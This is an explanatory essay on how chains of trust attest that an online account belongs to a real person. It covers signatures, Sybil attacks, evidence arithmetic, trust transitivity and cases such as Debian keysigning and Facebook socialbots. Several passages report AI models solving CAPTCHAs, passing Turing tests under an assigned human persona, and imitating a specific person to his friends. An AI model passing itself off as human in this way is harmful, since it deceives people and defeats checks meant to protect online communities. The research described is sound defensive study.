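# Vouching for Humanness: How Chains of Trust Work and Where They Break

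## What does it mean to vouch that someone is human?

To vouch that someone is human is to tell others, who cannot check for themselves, that a real person is behind an account, a message or a cryptographic key. Online services want this assurance where one party could otherwise cast many votes, claim many free trials or welfare payments, or fill a discussion with its own posts. Friends vouch for friends on invitation-only networks, banks confirm their customers' identities to other firms, and at least one company scans people's irises and gives each person a credential to show elsewhere. In each case, the party making the decision relies on a check done by someone else, either directly or through intermediaries, and this sequence is called a chain of trust.

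### One chain, link by link

Suppose a forum puts a "human" badge beside some members' names. Ruth has the badge. Omar, who has never met Ruth, takes one of her posts a little more seriously because of the badge. The chain of trust between them includes four organisations.

| Party | What it checks for itself | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Passport office | Ruth's birth record, photograph and earlier passports | A signed passport |
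| Bank | That the passport is genuine and that the face on camera matches it | A statement that the bank has identified this customer |
| Wallet app | That whoever sets up the app can log in to the bank account | A credential tied to a key on the phone |
| Forum | That the credential is valid and comes from a wallet it accepts | The badge |
| Omar | Nothing | |

Each organisation passes on an attestation, a statement by one party about another, usually signed. The issuer checks and signs, the relying party accepts the statement instead of checking, and the holder, here Ruth, presents the result. Most organisations in a chain play two of these roles. The bank is a relying party when it reads the passport and an issuer when it confirms Ruth's identity to the wallet app.

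Each link in the chain relies on a digital signature. A signer has two numbers called keys, and keeps one private and publishes the other. A program computes the signature, which is also a number, from the private key and the text of a statement. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text, and changing a single letter makes the check fail. Ruth's phone has a key pair too, and the wallet company signs a statement that contains the phone's public key. When the forum sends the phone a new random number to sign, a valid signature shows that the phone has the matching private key.

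A valid signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the statement is true. If a bank clerk accepts a forged passport, the bank's signature is as valid as it would be for a genuine one, and the wallet app and the forum will rely on it. What is being attested also changes along the chain. The passport office attested a name, a date of birth and a photograph, while the wallet app attests that somebody logged in to a bank account from a certain phone. Omar takes this to mean that the person is human.

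### Five claims in one word

That one word covers at least five claims, and each can fail while the ones above it hold.

1. *Existence.* A person was there at enrolment: the bank's camera saw a living face, and not a recording or a synthetic image.
2. *Uniqueness.* That person had not enrolled before. Ruth does not already have a badge under another name.
3. *Handover.* This key went to that person, and not to someone who had tricked Ruth out of her bank password.
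4. *Present use.* The same person is using the key now. Ruth has not since lost the phone, sold the account or died.
5. *Acting for oneself.* Ruth is posting on her own account, not for a firm that pays her to, and not through a program that writes in her name.

An issuer can establish existence, uniqueness and handover once and sign the result. Because that record describes a past day, it will be as accurate in a year as it is today. Present use and acting for oneself have to be checked at the moment of the post, when the issuer is not present. The forum can partly check present use by requesting a fresh signature from the phone, which can require a fingerprint before signing. But a fingerprint cannot show whether Ruth is working for herself or for a hirer.

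*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a chain with nearly the same links as Ruth's and the same limit. The chain starts with the digital identity wallets that European Union states must offer their residents. The wallet shows state-issued identity data to a single issuer, the issuer gives the person's browser a limited stock of anonymous tokens, and the browser spends one token at each site. A token shows the site that somebody with a state identity vouches for the visiting software. It does not show whether that person is reading the page or has sent a program to fetch it, or whether the owner lent the token to a program or sold it. Porcelli deliberately accepts this and limits only the number of tokens.

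Three families of systems produce most attestations of humanness, and they address different parts of the list. In a web of trust, individuals vouch for people they know. The model is PGP, an email encryption program whose users sign one another's public keys to confirm who owns them. Such a vouch supports existence and handover, often very well, since the voucher may have known the person for years. It does little to establish uniqueness, because Ruth's friend knows that she is real but not whether other friends have vouched for her under a second name.

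A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person, without revealing who, and each issuer gives a person only one. The issuer therefore vouches for the holder's uniqueness as well as their existence. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a 2020 review of such systems, mainly those without a central registry, divides uniqueness into two requirements, that no two people share an identifier and that no person obtain more than one. World, a company that scans irises, says it has verified about 18 million people. The holder receives the credential at enrolment, and after that it is tied to them only through the phone that stores it.

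Financial firms must check their customers' identities, a process called "know your customer", or KYC. These checks support existence and handover and attach a legal name to both. They were never meant to support uniqueness across firms, so Ruth can bank with five of them. Banks do ask whether a customer is acting for somebody else, but they are asking about money, not forum posts.

### Why not test the visitor directly?

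A forum could skip the chain and test Ruth itself, as sites did for years. Those tests have lost much of their value.

A website that lets everyone in can no longer assume that a request probably comes from a person. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure firm, attributed 57.5% of webpage requests to bots in June 2026. The security firm Thales put automated traffic at 53% for 2025, in a report summarised in Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*. Both firms sell protection against bots, and there is no standard way to measure bot traffic because no provider sees the whole web. One crawler can also fetch thousands of pages while a reader finishes one, so these figures are weak evidence of what share of a forum's members are people.

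Websites used to rely on CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, to tell the two apart. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial services that sell solutions. Every service passed all 100 trials against reCAPTCHA v2, Google's checkbox with its grids of images. Across the puzzle types, prices ranged from ten cents to five dollars per thousand solutions. Response times suggest that some services use programs and that others may pay people. When a person solves the puzzle for a service, the site is right that a human solved it, but it lets in whoever bought the solution.

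AI agents can also solve many of these puzzles unaided. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle, with each model operating the page itself. On clean pages, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% on average, and the other models solved between 9% and 74%. Scores fell on cluttered pages, and fell further when the page also checked the clicks and drags that led to the answer. Newer models have since been released and would probably score higher.

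reCAPTCHA v3 held up better. It shows no puzzle and silently scores each visit, and the seven services got past it only 23% of the time on average. Ousat and colleagues then kept the AI agent the same and changed the browser around it. With two of the agents, visits from a newly created Google account failed every time, while visits from an account with a long, ordinary history got through. The score depended far more on the account's past than on anything the visitor did. reCAPTCHA v3 was the most common defence they studied, present on about two thirds of the sites where they found any, and these results suggest it is more a short chain of trust leading back to Google than a test of the visitor.

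Conversation doesn't reliably show that someone is human either. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports experiments in which each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time, then had to pick the person. After five minutes, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of games when the researchers had told the model to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and in 36% without that persona. In fifteen-minute games with the newer GPT-5, they picked the model 59% of the time. Judges who knew more about language models, or used them more, did no better.

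Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish to be harder for a model because it has far less Finnish to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They found no such effect. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose ChatGPT 5.2 and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on colloquial language were wrong more often than right.

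For vouching, the more worrying question is whether friends can still recognise each other. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built an imitation of one of the paper's authors from ten years of private messages and compared it with the real author in chats with friends and colleagues. The friends and colleagues picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too few rounds to tell whether they did better than guessing. Players also had to keep to a set topic, to prevent questions such as what one of them gave the other for a birthday, which is what a suspicious friend would ask. The result is a reason to doubt vouches that rest on text messages alone, but it has no bearing on vouches from people who have met the person they vouch for.

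Puzzles and conversations are meant to show who is at the keyboard now, which is what chains of trust are weakest at showing. A forum that replaces its CAPTCHA with a credential gives up that check in return for better evidence that a person once enrolled, and perhaps that this person enrolled only once.

### One person, many members

Even a perfect test of humanness can't show that a person has only one identity. The same person could pass it on Monday and again on Tuesday under another name. Using many identities to pose as many people is called a Sybil attack. It undermines anything that depends on counting people, such as a poll, a payment per person, or a rule that three members must vouch for each newcomer.

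The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks, in which computers cooperate with nobody in charge. Douceur distinguishes entities, the actual machines, from identities, the names under which they appear. To learn whether two identities belong to different entities, a participant that sees only messages can ask a trusted agency, run its own tests, or rely on the word of participants it has already accepted. Douceur proves that without the agency, both tests and vouching can let one entity pass as several.

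A test can show that two applicants are separate entities only if it requires something that one entity could not do alone, such as a large amount of computation within a time limit. An attacker with a thousand times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as a thousand participants. If the tester does not examine all applicants at the same time, the attacker can pass as any number of participants by reusing the same resources for one test after another.

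Suppose that members admit anyone who has *q* vouches. Attackers who control *q* accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. With *q* = 3, three dishonest members can do this, and so can a single attacker with the resources of four ordinary members. Unless honest members coordinate, even the weakest attacker can approach them three at a time, using a new name each time, and each trio will vouch in good faith for a different name. With *C* honest members, the attacker gets *C*/*q* identities, rounded down, which is 1,000 in a network with 3,000 honest members.

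Closing these routes would require participants to have nearly identical resources, everyone to test all identities at the same time, and each identity to receive more vouches than there are bad participants in the system. Douceur concluded that no large system can meet these conditions. Sybil attacks therefore remain possible without a central authority, but they may not always be worthwhile for the attacker, and a network of vouches may still be able to keep them small.

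Computing power varies enormously, but everyone has one body and can sit only one live test at a time. Idena, a network that tested its members to check that they were human, relied on this limit by holding the tests at the same moment. It still ran into trouble, Porcelli notes, because operators paid real people for access to their keys, so many of the people who passed were not acting for themselves.

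The other solution is an authority that certifies one identity per entity. Many systems implicitly depend on one. Douceur mentions a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the body that allocates those addresses. A forum that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies in the same way.

In Ruth's chain the authority is the passport office, but its one-per-person rule holds on the forum only if every later link preserves it. Ruth can use one passport to open accounts at two banks. If the wallet app counts bank accounts instead of passports, she can get two credentials and two badges, even though every signature is valid. Porcelli's design has a similar gap. European rules require the state identity data to be unique to each person within a country, but the current wallet specifications let a user hold several pseudonyms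 with the same issuer, so for now the cap on tokens applies to each pseudonym rather than each person.

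## How much does a chain of vouches prove?

A bank's check makes it more likely that Ruth is a person. To work out how much more likely, the forum needs to know how often the check passes people, how often it passes bots, and what share of applicants were people to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the three. It is simplest to use with odds. If 60% of the forum's applicants are human, the odds that any one of them is human are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the rule is:

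odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of humans who pass divided by the share of bots that pass. If the check passes 99% of humans and 2% of bots, the ratio is 0.99 / 0.02 = 49.5. Passing then raises the odds that an applicant is human from 1.5 to 74.25, a probability of about 98.7%. Counting applicants gives the same result. Out of 1,000, 594 of the 600 humans and 8 of the 400 bots pass, so 594 of the 602 who pass are human.

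Now suppose that more bots sign up, until they outnumber humans 100 to 1. The check is as accurate as before, but the odds that an applicant is human start at 0.01, and passing the check raises them only to 0.495, a probability of about 33%. Out of 100 humans and 10,000 bots, the check stops 98% of the bots, but the remaining 200 get badges along with 99 humans, so about two-thirds of the badges belong to bots.

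So the forum can't adopt the bank's success rate, even if the bank correctly reports that 98.7% of the customers it passes are human, because that figure depends on who applies to banks. The forum can use the bank's likelihood ratio, but it has to estimate for itself what share of its own applicants are bots. Even the ratio will be too high if the forum's attackers are more skilled than the bank's. The ratio is also far more sensitive to the bot pass rate than to the human pass rate. Passing every human instead of 99% would raise it only from 49.5 to 50, while halving the bot pass rate would double it.

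### When a second check adds nothing

Suppose Ruth also has a badge from a dating site. If the site ran its own check with the same pass rates, and its mistakes had nothing to do with the bank's, the forum could multiply the odds that she is human by 49.5 again. Those odds would rise to about 3,675 to 1, and the chance that Ruth is a bot would fall from about 1.3% to about 0.03%.

But perhaps the dating site admits everyone the bank has passed. Then every bot and human that got past the bank also gets past the dating site, so the second badge has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the chance that Ruth is a bot is still 1.3%. A forum that multiplies the two badges' likelihood ratios anyway will expect one bot in about 3,700 badge holders when there is one in 75.

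Most real cases probably lie in between. The ratio for a second check has to be calculated from applicants who passed the first. If the bank and the dating site buy the same face-matching software, half of the bots that fooled the bank might fool the dating site too. The second ratio is then 0.99 / 0.5, or about 2, and the chance that the applicant is a bot falls only to about 0.7%.

### What a long chain loses

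Ruth's badge means what Omar thinks it means only if each of the four organisations in her chain has done its part properly and Ruth still has the phone. If each of these five conditions holds in 98% of cases and the failures are independent, all five hold in 0.98⁵ of cases, or about 90%.

Multiplication is valid when each 98% is the share of cases in which that step works *given that the earlier steps worked*. This is true if the steps fail independently, but not if their failures share a cause. A thief who has both Ruth's passport and her phone, for example, could break several steps at once. If the five failures always happened together, the chain would hold in 98% of cases, and if no two ever happened together, it would hold in 90%. Assuming independence therefore gives nearly the lowest possible figure for a chain, but it can be far too optimistic for parallel checks, as with the dating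 site.

The 90% is the chance that nothing in the chain broke, not the chance that Ruth is human. She may be a real person whose bank made a mistake. If a broken chain is no evidence either way, the forum's starting figure of 60% applies to the remaining 10% of cases, and the overall probability that she is human is about 96%. That estimate is generous, because applicants with broken chains are more likely to be bots. The 98% figures also depend on who is applying, since a step that rarely fails for ordinary customers may fail often for people trying to break it.

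### Attackers choose their issuer

A forum that wants to be easy to join will accept credentials from several issuers. Suppose it accepts five, which wrongly pass 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 10% of bots. Someone who wants to get a bot in will go to the issuer that passes 10%, so the forum faces that rate. The average, about 2.3%, would apply if bots picked an issuer at random.

Attackers can also try again. An attacker with a 10% chance per try has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ chance, or about 88%, of succeeding at least once in twenty independent tries. If every bot operator did this, 88% of them would end up with a badge, compared with 99% of humans. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.13, so the forum's 60% would rise only to 63%. Dropping the weakest issuer would reduce an attacker's chance to 1% per try, or about 18% over twenty tries, which is a larger reduction than any improvement to the other four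 could achieve. Limiting retries also helps, if issuers can recognise a returning applicant.

The tries may not be independent. An issuer that rejects a forged passport once will probably reject it again, while an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts.

Attackers who can choose where to attack will look for the weakest point, so it matters more than the average. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) scores add-on packages for AI agents and never scores a package higher than the least trusted one it depends on. It also multiplies trust along a chain of dependencies. Each dependency counts once, however many routes lead to it, which avoids one form of double counting.

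### Does trust pass along a chain?

These calculations assume that Omar can trust the bank because he trusts the forum. A relation that carries over in this way, such as "taller than", is called transitive. *Transitive Trust*, a Columbia University lecture slide, states that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it.

Christianson and Harbison (1997) argued in *Why isn't trust transitive?* that if trust is transitive, B can add to the list of parties A trusts without A's consent, and A cannot limit the risk. They called this "unintensional transitivity" and argued that the supposed proofs of it rest on logical assumptions that nobody should accept.

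Much of the disagreement is about the word "trust". *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* treats reliance as a fact about the world and trust as a state of mind. In its example, a passenger who relies on a pilot also relies on the pilot's ground crew, whether or not the passenger wants to. Reliance is transitive, but people can easily distrust someone who is trusted by a person they trust. The Columbia slide is right about Omar's exposure, because if the bank's checks fail, his belief about Ruth may be wrong even if he has never heard of the bank. But this doesn't mean he has any reason to think the bank is careful.

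Trust can also fail to carry over even when everyone is honest. In *Living in an Impossible World*, Christianson (2013) imagines that Bob's mechanic, Carol, has always given him excellent service, so he recommends her to Alice. But Carol takes special care of Bob's car because she is attracted to him. Alice gets worse service than Bob does, even though he was right to trust Carol and told Alice the truth.

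Christianson then tries to prove that trust is transitive, to find out where the proof fails. The working definition is that A trusts B about some claim if A would believe it on learning that B said it. Suppose that Alice trusts Bob, knows that Bob trusts Carol, and hears Carol make a claim. Alice might reason as follows:

1. If Bob knew what Carol had said, he would believe the claim, because he trusts her.
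2. Bob is competent, so what he would believe on the facts is true.
3. The claim is therefore true.

The argument seems flawed because it never uses Bob's honesty, which ought to matter. The mistake is in the first step, where Alice assumes that Bob would understand Carol's words as she does. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol holds a spare copy of Bob's cryptographic key and must either publish it or destroy it in an emergency. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain number. Bob and Carol have privately agreed that this message means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice now falsely believes that the number is Bob's key, although Bob has told her nothing and Carol has done what Bob wanted.

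Ruth's chain can fail in the same way, even if nobody lies and every signature is valid. Suppose the bank and the wallet company agreed in their contract that "customer identified" includes accounts run by a relative under a power of attorney. The forum has never read the contract, so it concludes from the confirmation that the account holder was at the keyboard.

The argument shows that trust doesn't pass along a chain automatically. Omar might still be right to trust the bank after looking into it. The argument also doesn't invalidate the earlier calculations, but they need pass rates that apply to the forum's question and its applicants. Those rates can't be inferred from the bank's confidence in itself or the wallet company's confidence in the bank.

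One repair is to let each party judge only its neighbour. Christianson mentions a transitive version of trust, called Trust*, in which parties underwrite one another's promises. The wallet company would compensate the forum for a false credential, and the bank would give the wallet company a similar guarantee. The forum then needs to know only whether the wallet company will pay. Herald, Clarke and Christianson, in *A non-transitive trust model for key distribution*, also start from the view that trust is subjective and non-transitive, and try to reduce the user's own risk. Compensation suits a lost payment better than a rigged vote, where it is hard to say who lost what.

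Another approach is to build groups in which trust carries over more easily. *The Topology of Communities of Trust* explores how such groups can form and warns that they may become insular and hostile to outsiders. The same mechanisms produce the benefits and the harm, so a community can reduce the harm but not remove it.

### Trust in a key and trust in its owner

A signature leaves the relying party with two things to decide: whether the key really belongs to the supposed signer, and whether the signer checks carefully before signing. In 1996 Maurer, in *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure*, built a formal model around this distinction. Alice starts with beliefs about which keys are authentic and whom she trusts. She also collects certificates, which are signed statements about who owns a key, and recommendations, which are signed statements about who is trustworthy. Two rules let her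 draw conclusions:

- If Alice knows X's key, trusts X to certify keys, and holds X's certificate for Y's key, she may accept Y's key.
- If Alice knows X's key, trusts X to recommend certifiers, and holds X's recommendation of Y, she may trust Y to certify keys.

The second rule uses a higher level of trust than the first, and a further level covers recommending the people who recommend certifiers. Maurer expected trust to fade so quickly along a path of recommendations that a sensible system would use only a few levels. PGP's web of trust has only the first rule, and its users decide for themselves whom to trust.

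The model was designed to establish who owns a key, but it fits Ruth's chain if a certificate also states that the owner is human. The forum knows the wallet company's key and trusts the company to issue credentials properly, so it can accept the key on Ruth's phone. The forum needs a higher level of trust to let the wallet company decide which banks are careful enough, because a company can be careful in its own work but judge banks poorly.

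The rules also block circular arguments. Suppose a trade association whose judgement the forum respects appears to have recommended the wallet company, but the forum got the association's key from the wallet company. A dishonest wallet company could have invented the key and signed the recommendation itself. Under Maurer's rules, the forum can't use the recommendation until it has confirmed the association's key in some other way.

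Maurer gives each starting statement a probability and defines confidence in a conclusion as the probability that Alice can derive it from the statements that hold. In one example, Alice is 90% sure of X's key and 70% sure of X's reliability, and X's certificate for Bob's key has a value of 80%. Her confidence in Bob's key is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50. A separate path through Y gives 0.61, and the two paths together give 0.81.

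If both paths instead lead to a third party, Z, who certifies Bob's key, confidence falls to 0.54. Treating the two paths through Z as independent would give 0.61, which is too high because it counts Z's reliability twice. Another certificate between people already on the paths adds little. Without Z, a certificate from X for Y's key raises confidence only from 0.81 to 0.825, while an independent third path, with every value at 0.8, raises it to 0.906. For the forum, a dating site that checks faces itself would add more confidence than any number of services that rely on the same bank.

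Maurer acknowledges the model's drawbacks. Users have to supply exact probabilities, which few could justify. The computation needed for a confidence value can grow exponentially with the number of paths, and so can the description of how parties' failures are related, for instance when two certifiers belong to the same organisation. The model also leaves out withdrawn certificates. A low confidence value isn't evidence of fraud, because a conclusion that Alice can't derive may still be true. The formula has no term for the share of bots among applicants, so unless the forum includes that share in its starting figures, it will get the same confidence value when many applicants are bots as when few are.

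### Adding room for doubt

A single probability can't distinguish a bank known to be right half the time from one nobody knows anything about. Jøsang (1999), in *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Certification Chains*, therefore used three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The known bank gets (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the unknown one gets (0, 0, 1). The system, called subjective logic, has one operation for passing an opinion along a chain and another for combining opinions.

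Passing an opinion along is called discounting. Omar multiplies the forum's belief and disbelief about Ruth by his own belief in the forum's recommendations, and everything left over becomes uncertainty. With invented figures:

| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar on the forum's recommendations | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The forum on whether Ruth is human | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
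| Omar on whether Ruth is human | 0.855 | 0.009 | 0.136 |
| The same opinion, combined with itself by mistake | 0.917 | 0.010 | 0.073 |

Omar's distrust of the forum makes him less sure that Ruth is human, but it doesn't make him think she is a bot. This seems right, since a bad recommender's word is weak evidence either way. Five links with belief 0.98 and uncertainty 0.02 give a belief of 0.90, as before, and the remaining 0.10 is uncertainty.

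Discounting requires the forum to make the same recommendations to everyone, but Jøsang points out that parties may not do this. A forum that sells advertising has a reason to tell advertisers, and Omar, that its members are human.

The other operation, called consensus or fusion, combines opinions from independent sources and reduces uncertainty. If Omar hears the same opinion by two routes and fuses it with itself, uncertainty falls by almost half although he has learned nothing, as the last row of the table shows. Jøsang found this mistake in PGP. A user might accept a key after four moderately trusted people have signed it, not knowing that all four relied on the same fifth person and that their signatures therefore provide no more evidence than one would. Kohlas and Maurer, in *Confidence Valuation in a Public-Key Infrastructure Based on Uncertain Evidence*, also used PGP to show that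 improvised trust calculations can lead to odd conclusions.

Jøsang proposes that people vouch only for what they know first-hand and otherwise pass on the original statement unchanged, so that the recipient can spot repeats. The dating site would forward the bank's statement instead of issuing a new badge. The forum would then see that both badges came from one check, but it would also learn where Ruth banks. Even full disclosure isn't enough in some networks, because if one recommender has partly relied on another, the recipient must either discard some evidence or count some of it twice.

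Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, traced part of this trouble to discounting itself. Fusion adds up pieces of evidence, while discounting multiplies probabilities, so the result can depend on which is done first. Suppose Omar has belief 0.9 and uncertainty 0.1 in a friend who has had 36 good experiences with Ruth. If the friend reports all 36 at once, Omar gets the equivalent of about 12 experiences. If the friend reports 18 and then another 18, and Omar discounts each report before adding them, he gets about 17. Jøsang would reply that the second method is illegitimate because it uses Omar's opinion of the friend twice. Škorić and colleagues propose scaling the amount of evidence directly instead. With a weight of 0.9, Omar then gets 32.4 either way.

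This makes the arithmetic consistent, but no formula can detect that two reports are copies if the people sending them conceal it. Current versions of subjective logic leave the user to decide whether sources are independent. *PaTAS* (2025), which applies the logic to neural networks, lists several kinds of fusion and selects one based on whether the sources are independent or correlated.

Other designs assume independence. *NostrAgent* (2026), an identity scheme for AI agents, multiplies confidence along each path of attestations, halves the result for every link by default, and combines the paths as independent evidence. A two-link path with full confidence scores 0.25, and four such paths score 0.68. If all four repeated one party's claim, they would be no stronger evidence than one path. The design bounds the error from assuming independence and relies on a cost for each new identity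 to discourage attackers from creating many.

There may be no perfect formula. Muller (2023), in *A Difficulty in Trust Modelling*, proved that no model with both chaining and fusion can match any consistent set of beliefs about how people behave if it also follows some natural-looking rules about uncertainty. One of those rules is that more evidence always reduces uncertainty. But if enough people contradict each other, the listener ends up as uncertain as before, while the model's uncertainty must still fall. Muller considers this rule the most likely one to give up.

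Models that use a single number with no measure of uncertainty do even worse. They can combine evidence consistently only if there are at most two kinds of party, each with fixed behaviour. The forum's first calculation met this condition because it assumed that humans pass 99% of the time and bots 2%. It would no longer do so if some bots passed more often than others. Muller also shows that in some networks a tiny error in one opinion can lead to a completely wrong conclusion, but thinks such networks are unlikely in practice and expects that good practical models exist.

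## What mistakes come from trusting an earlier check?

Formulas for combining evidence are useful only if the relying party has understood the evidence. It can go wrong before it reaches any arithmetic, by misjudging what an earlier check was worth. Four mistakes are common enough to have well-documented cases:

- reading more into an attestation than the issuer checked
- assuming that an honest person is also good at checking others
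- counting several voices as independent when they have one source
- treating an old check as if it described the present

### A touch on a security key

In 2021 Cloudflare tried to replace CAPTCHAs with a test called the Cryptographic Attestation of Personhood. Meunier announced the experiment on the company's blog in *Humanity wastes about 500 years per day on CAPTCHAs*. A visitor clicked a button marked "I am human", plugged in a USB security key and touched it. People normally use these small devices to log in, and the manufacturer seals a secret inside each one. The device signed a challenge from Cloudflare, and a chain of certificates linked the signature to the manufacturer. This took about five seconds, compared with an average of 32 for a CAPTCHA.

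The signature is good evidence that something touched a genuine key from a manufacturer on Cloudflare's list. Cloudflare wrote elsewhere that it wanted only "a single bit" of information, namely that the visitor owns a trustworthy security key. A website that concludes the visitor is human has to assume that only people touch security keys, and nobody in the chain has signed a statement saying so.

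In the announcement, Meunier acknowledged that a drinking bird, a toy that repeatedly dips its beak into a glass of water, could press the key's touch sensor and pass. Meunier replied that the bird could pass no faster than the key produces signatures, which was slower than commercial CAPTCHA-solving services. Cloudflare's other defences against bots would also stay in place.

That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to make abuse slow and expensive, but it gives up the claim, made in the test's name, that passing attests personhood. At five seconds a touch, one key could pass about 17,000 times a day, and an attacker could buy a second key to pass more often. Cloudflare also couldn't use the test to count people, because manufacturers protect privacy by giving the same identifier to a batch of at least 100,000 keys, and Cloudflare chose not to track individual ones. From the attestations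 alone, it couldn't tell a hundred visitors with a key each from one key touched a hundred times.

Later that year, in *More devices, fewer CAPTCHAs, happier users*, Cloudflare extended the test to devices with biometric sensors. According to Cloudflare's documentation, such a device confirms that someone entered a matching fingerprint. This rules out the bird, but not a person who touches the sensor to let a program in.

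### Honest people who check badly

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of the Linux operating system, uses PGP signatures to identify its developers. Its members used to collect these signatures at key-signing parties. Everyone brought a passport or identity card and a printed list of keys, looked at everyone else's document, and later signed the keys of the people whose documents seemed in order.

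In *What defines an identity?* (2014), the Debian developer Gunnar Wolf describes the 2005 party in Finland. More than 200 people stood face to face in a long ring and handed each other their documents. The first pairs chatted and took perhaps a minute. After two hours, Wolf writes, nobody was checking anything, and everyone trusted that somebody else would speak up if a document looked wrong.

The next year's event was on 19 May 2006 in Oaxtepec, Mexico, according to Debian's *Debconf6 Keysigning Party*. There the developer Martin Krafft showed participants an identity card that had Krafft's real name on it but was issued by the Transnational Republic, which is not a country. In an email to the project a few days later, Krafft (2006) reported showing the card to the owners of 120 of the listed keys, or as many of them as had turned up. Only about 10% noticed that it was unofficial and asked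 about it. Krafft had done this at two earlier events, with similar results.

The experiment was rough. Krafft thought of it halfway through the party, and the 10% is an estimate. Javier Fernández-Sanguino, who was there, objected that silence didn't necessarily mean acceptance, since some people quietly note which keys they won't sign. Krafft agreed but replied that counting signatures would mislead in the other direction, because many people never get round to signing after a party. Many participants also knew Krafft well. Wolf had known Krafft for three years and didn't need a document at all. We therefore can't tell from the result how many people would have signed a stranger's key.

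It does show how the group's safeguard failed. If one person in ten noticed, about a dozen of the 120 did, and the procedure needed only one warning to work. But when people refused the card, Krafft showed them an official one, and the line moved on. The loud objection came from one developer, Manoj Srivastava.

This could happen without anyone lying. In *Please revoke your signatures from Martin Kraff's keys* (2006), the mailing-list thread that followed, one participant admitted that most of them did not know what other countries consider official. Even an honest signature from someone in that position gives a stranger very little evidence that the document was genuine.

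The developers disagreed about the remedy. Steve Langasek argued that people who can't be relied on to check documents add nothing to the web of trust, and that having no signature is better than having a weak one. Krafft quoted this with approval but thought no rule would prevent human error, and wanted a signature to mean only that the signer was familiar with the person. Wolf takes a similar view and will sign for people known only by a pseudonym. Debian eventually changed its keysigning parties so that people talked more and did not all have to sign for one another. This makes better use of what friends know, but a relying party that needs a legal name must get it elsewhere.

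### Friends in common

On a social network, mutual friends work as an informal vouch. If ten of Ruth's friends are already connected to a stranger, Ruth may assume that ten people have looked at the account and found nothing wrong.

In *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues tested how far such connections could help fake accounts spread through Facebook in 2011. They ran 102 automated accounts, 49 male and 53 female, for eight weeks. The accounts had attractive profile pictures and posted random quotations. They first befriended one another so none would look friendless, then cut those ties once they had made outside friends.

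The bots then approached people in two phases:

| Phase | Requests sent | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook users picked at random | 5,053 | 976 | 19.3% |
| Friends of people who had already accepted | 3,517 | 1,921 | 54.6% |

In the second phase, the acceptance rate rose with the number of mutual friends, reaching as much as 80%. The bots' gender mattered less. In the first phase, people accepted 22.3% of requests from female profiles and 15.9% from male ones.

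Mutual friends probably don't explain the whole difference between the phases, because Boshmaf and colleagues did not assign people to the phases at random. Everyone in the second phase was a friend of somebody who had accepted a bot, so they may have been less cautious than average. They probably also had more friends, and in the first phase people with more friends were more likely to accept. Still, the link between mutual friends and acceptance fits an earlier study cited in the paper, which found that people were about three times as likely to accept a request when they shared friends with the sender.

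The people who accepted in the first phase had only the profile to go on. Those who accepted in the second could see that a friend had accepted, and may have taken this as a sign that the friend knew the account's owner. Ten people might therefore appear as mutual friends without any of them having checked who owned the account. This is worse than the dating site's reliance on Ruth's bank, where at least one real check was made, even though it was counted twice.

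Facebook's automated defences did not make up for the users' mistakes. The company blocked 20 of the 102 accounts, all after users had reported them as spam. In a pilot where the bots did not use quotations or start out as friends with one another, it had blocked 14 of 15. Boshmaf and colleagues concluded that systems that detect fake identities by their lack of social ties could not safely rely on Facebook friendships.

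These figures are old, and Facebook and its users have changed since. The rate for strangers has some independent support. An earlier experiment by Bilge and colleagues, which the paper also cites, found that about 20% of people accepted requests from invented strangers and more than 60% accepted requests from a forged duplicate of an existing friend. Unlike the 2011 bots, accounts run by current language models can hold a conversation. Wellyanto and colleagues' participants found it hard to recognise a friend over chat, so users who are suspicious of a request and send a message before accepting it would probably get less protection now than in 2011.

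People whose work calls for suspicion made the same mistake with "Robin Sage", an invented 25-year-old whom the security consultant Thomas Ryan placed on several social networks. The Washington Times (2010) reported that she gathered nearly 300 connections in less than a month, many of them people who worked for the military, intelligence agencies or defence contractors. Her profile listed ten years' experience in computer security, which meant she would have started at 15, and a job title that did not exist at the navy command where she supposedly worked. She shared her name with an annual US special-forces exercise. People offered to help her find work, invited her to speak at a conference and asked her to review a technical paper.

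Black Hat's *Getting In Bed With Robin Sage* (2010), the abstract of Ryan's conference talk on the exercise, says people trusted Sage because of her gender, occupation, credentials and existing connections. With only one profile and no comparison, Ryan could not separate these influences. The number of people who turned Sage down is also missing, so there is no acceptance rate to compare with Facebook's. Help Net Security's *US agency employees let invented woman expert into the network* describes a similar later test, in which a team used a fake expert named "Emily Williams" to deceive staff at a US government agency who were supposedly well informed about security.

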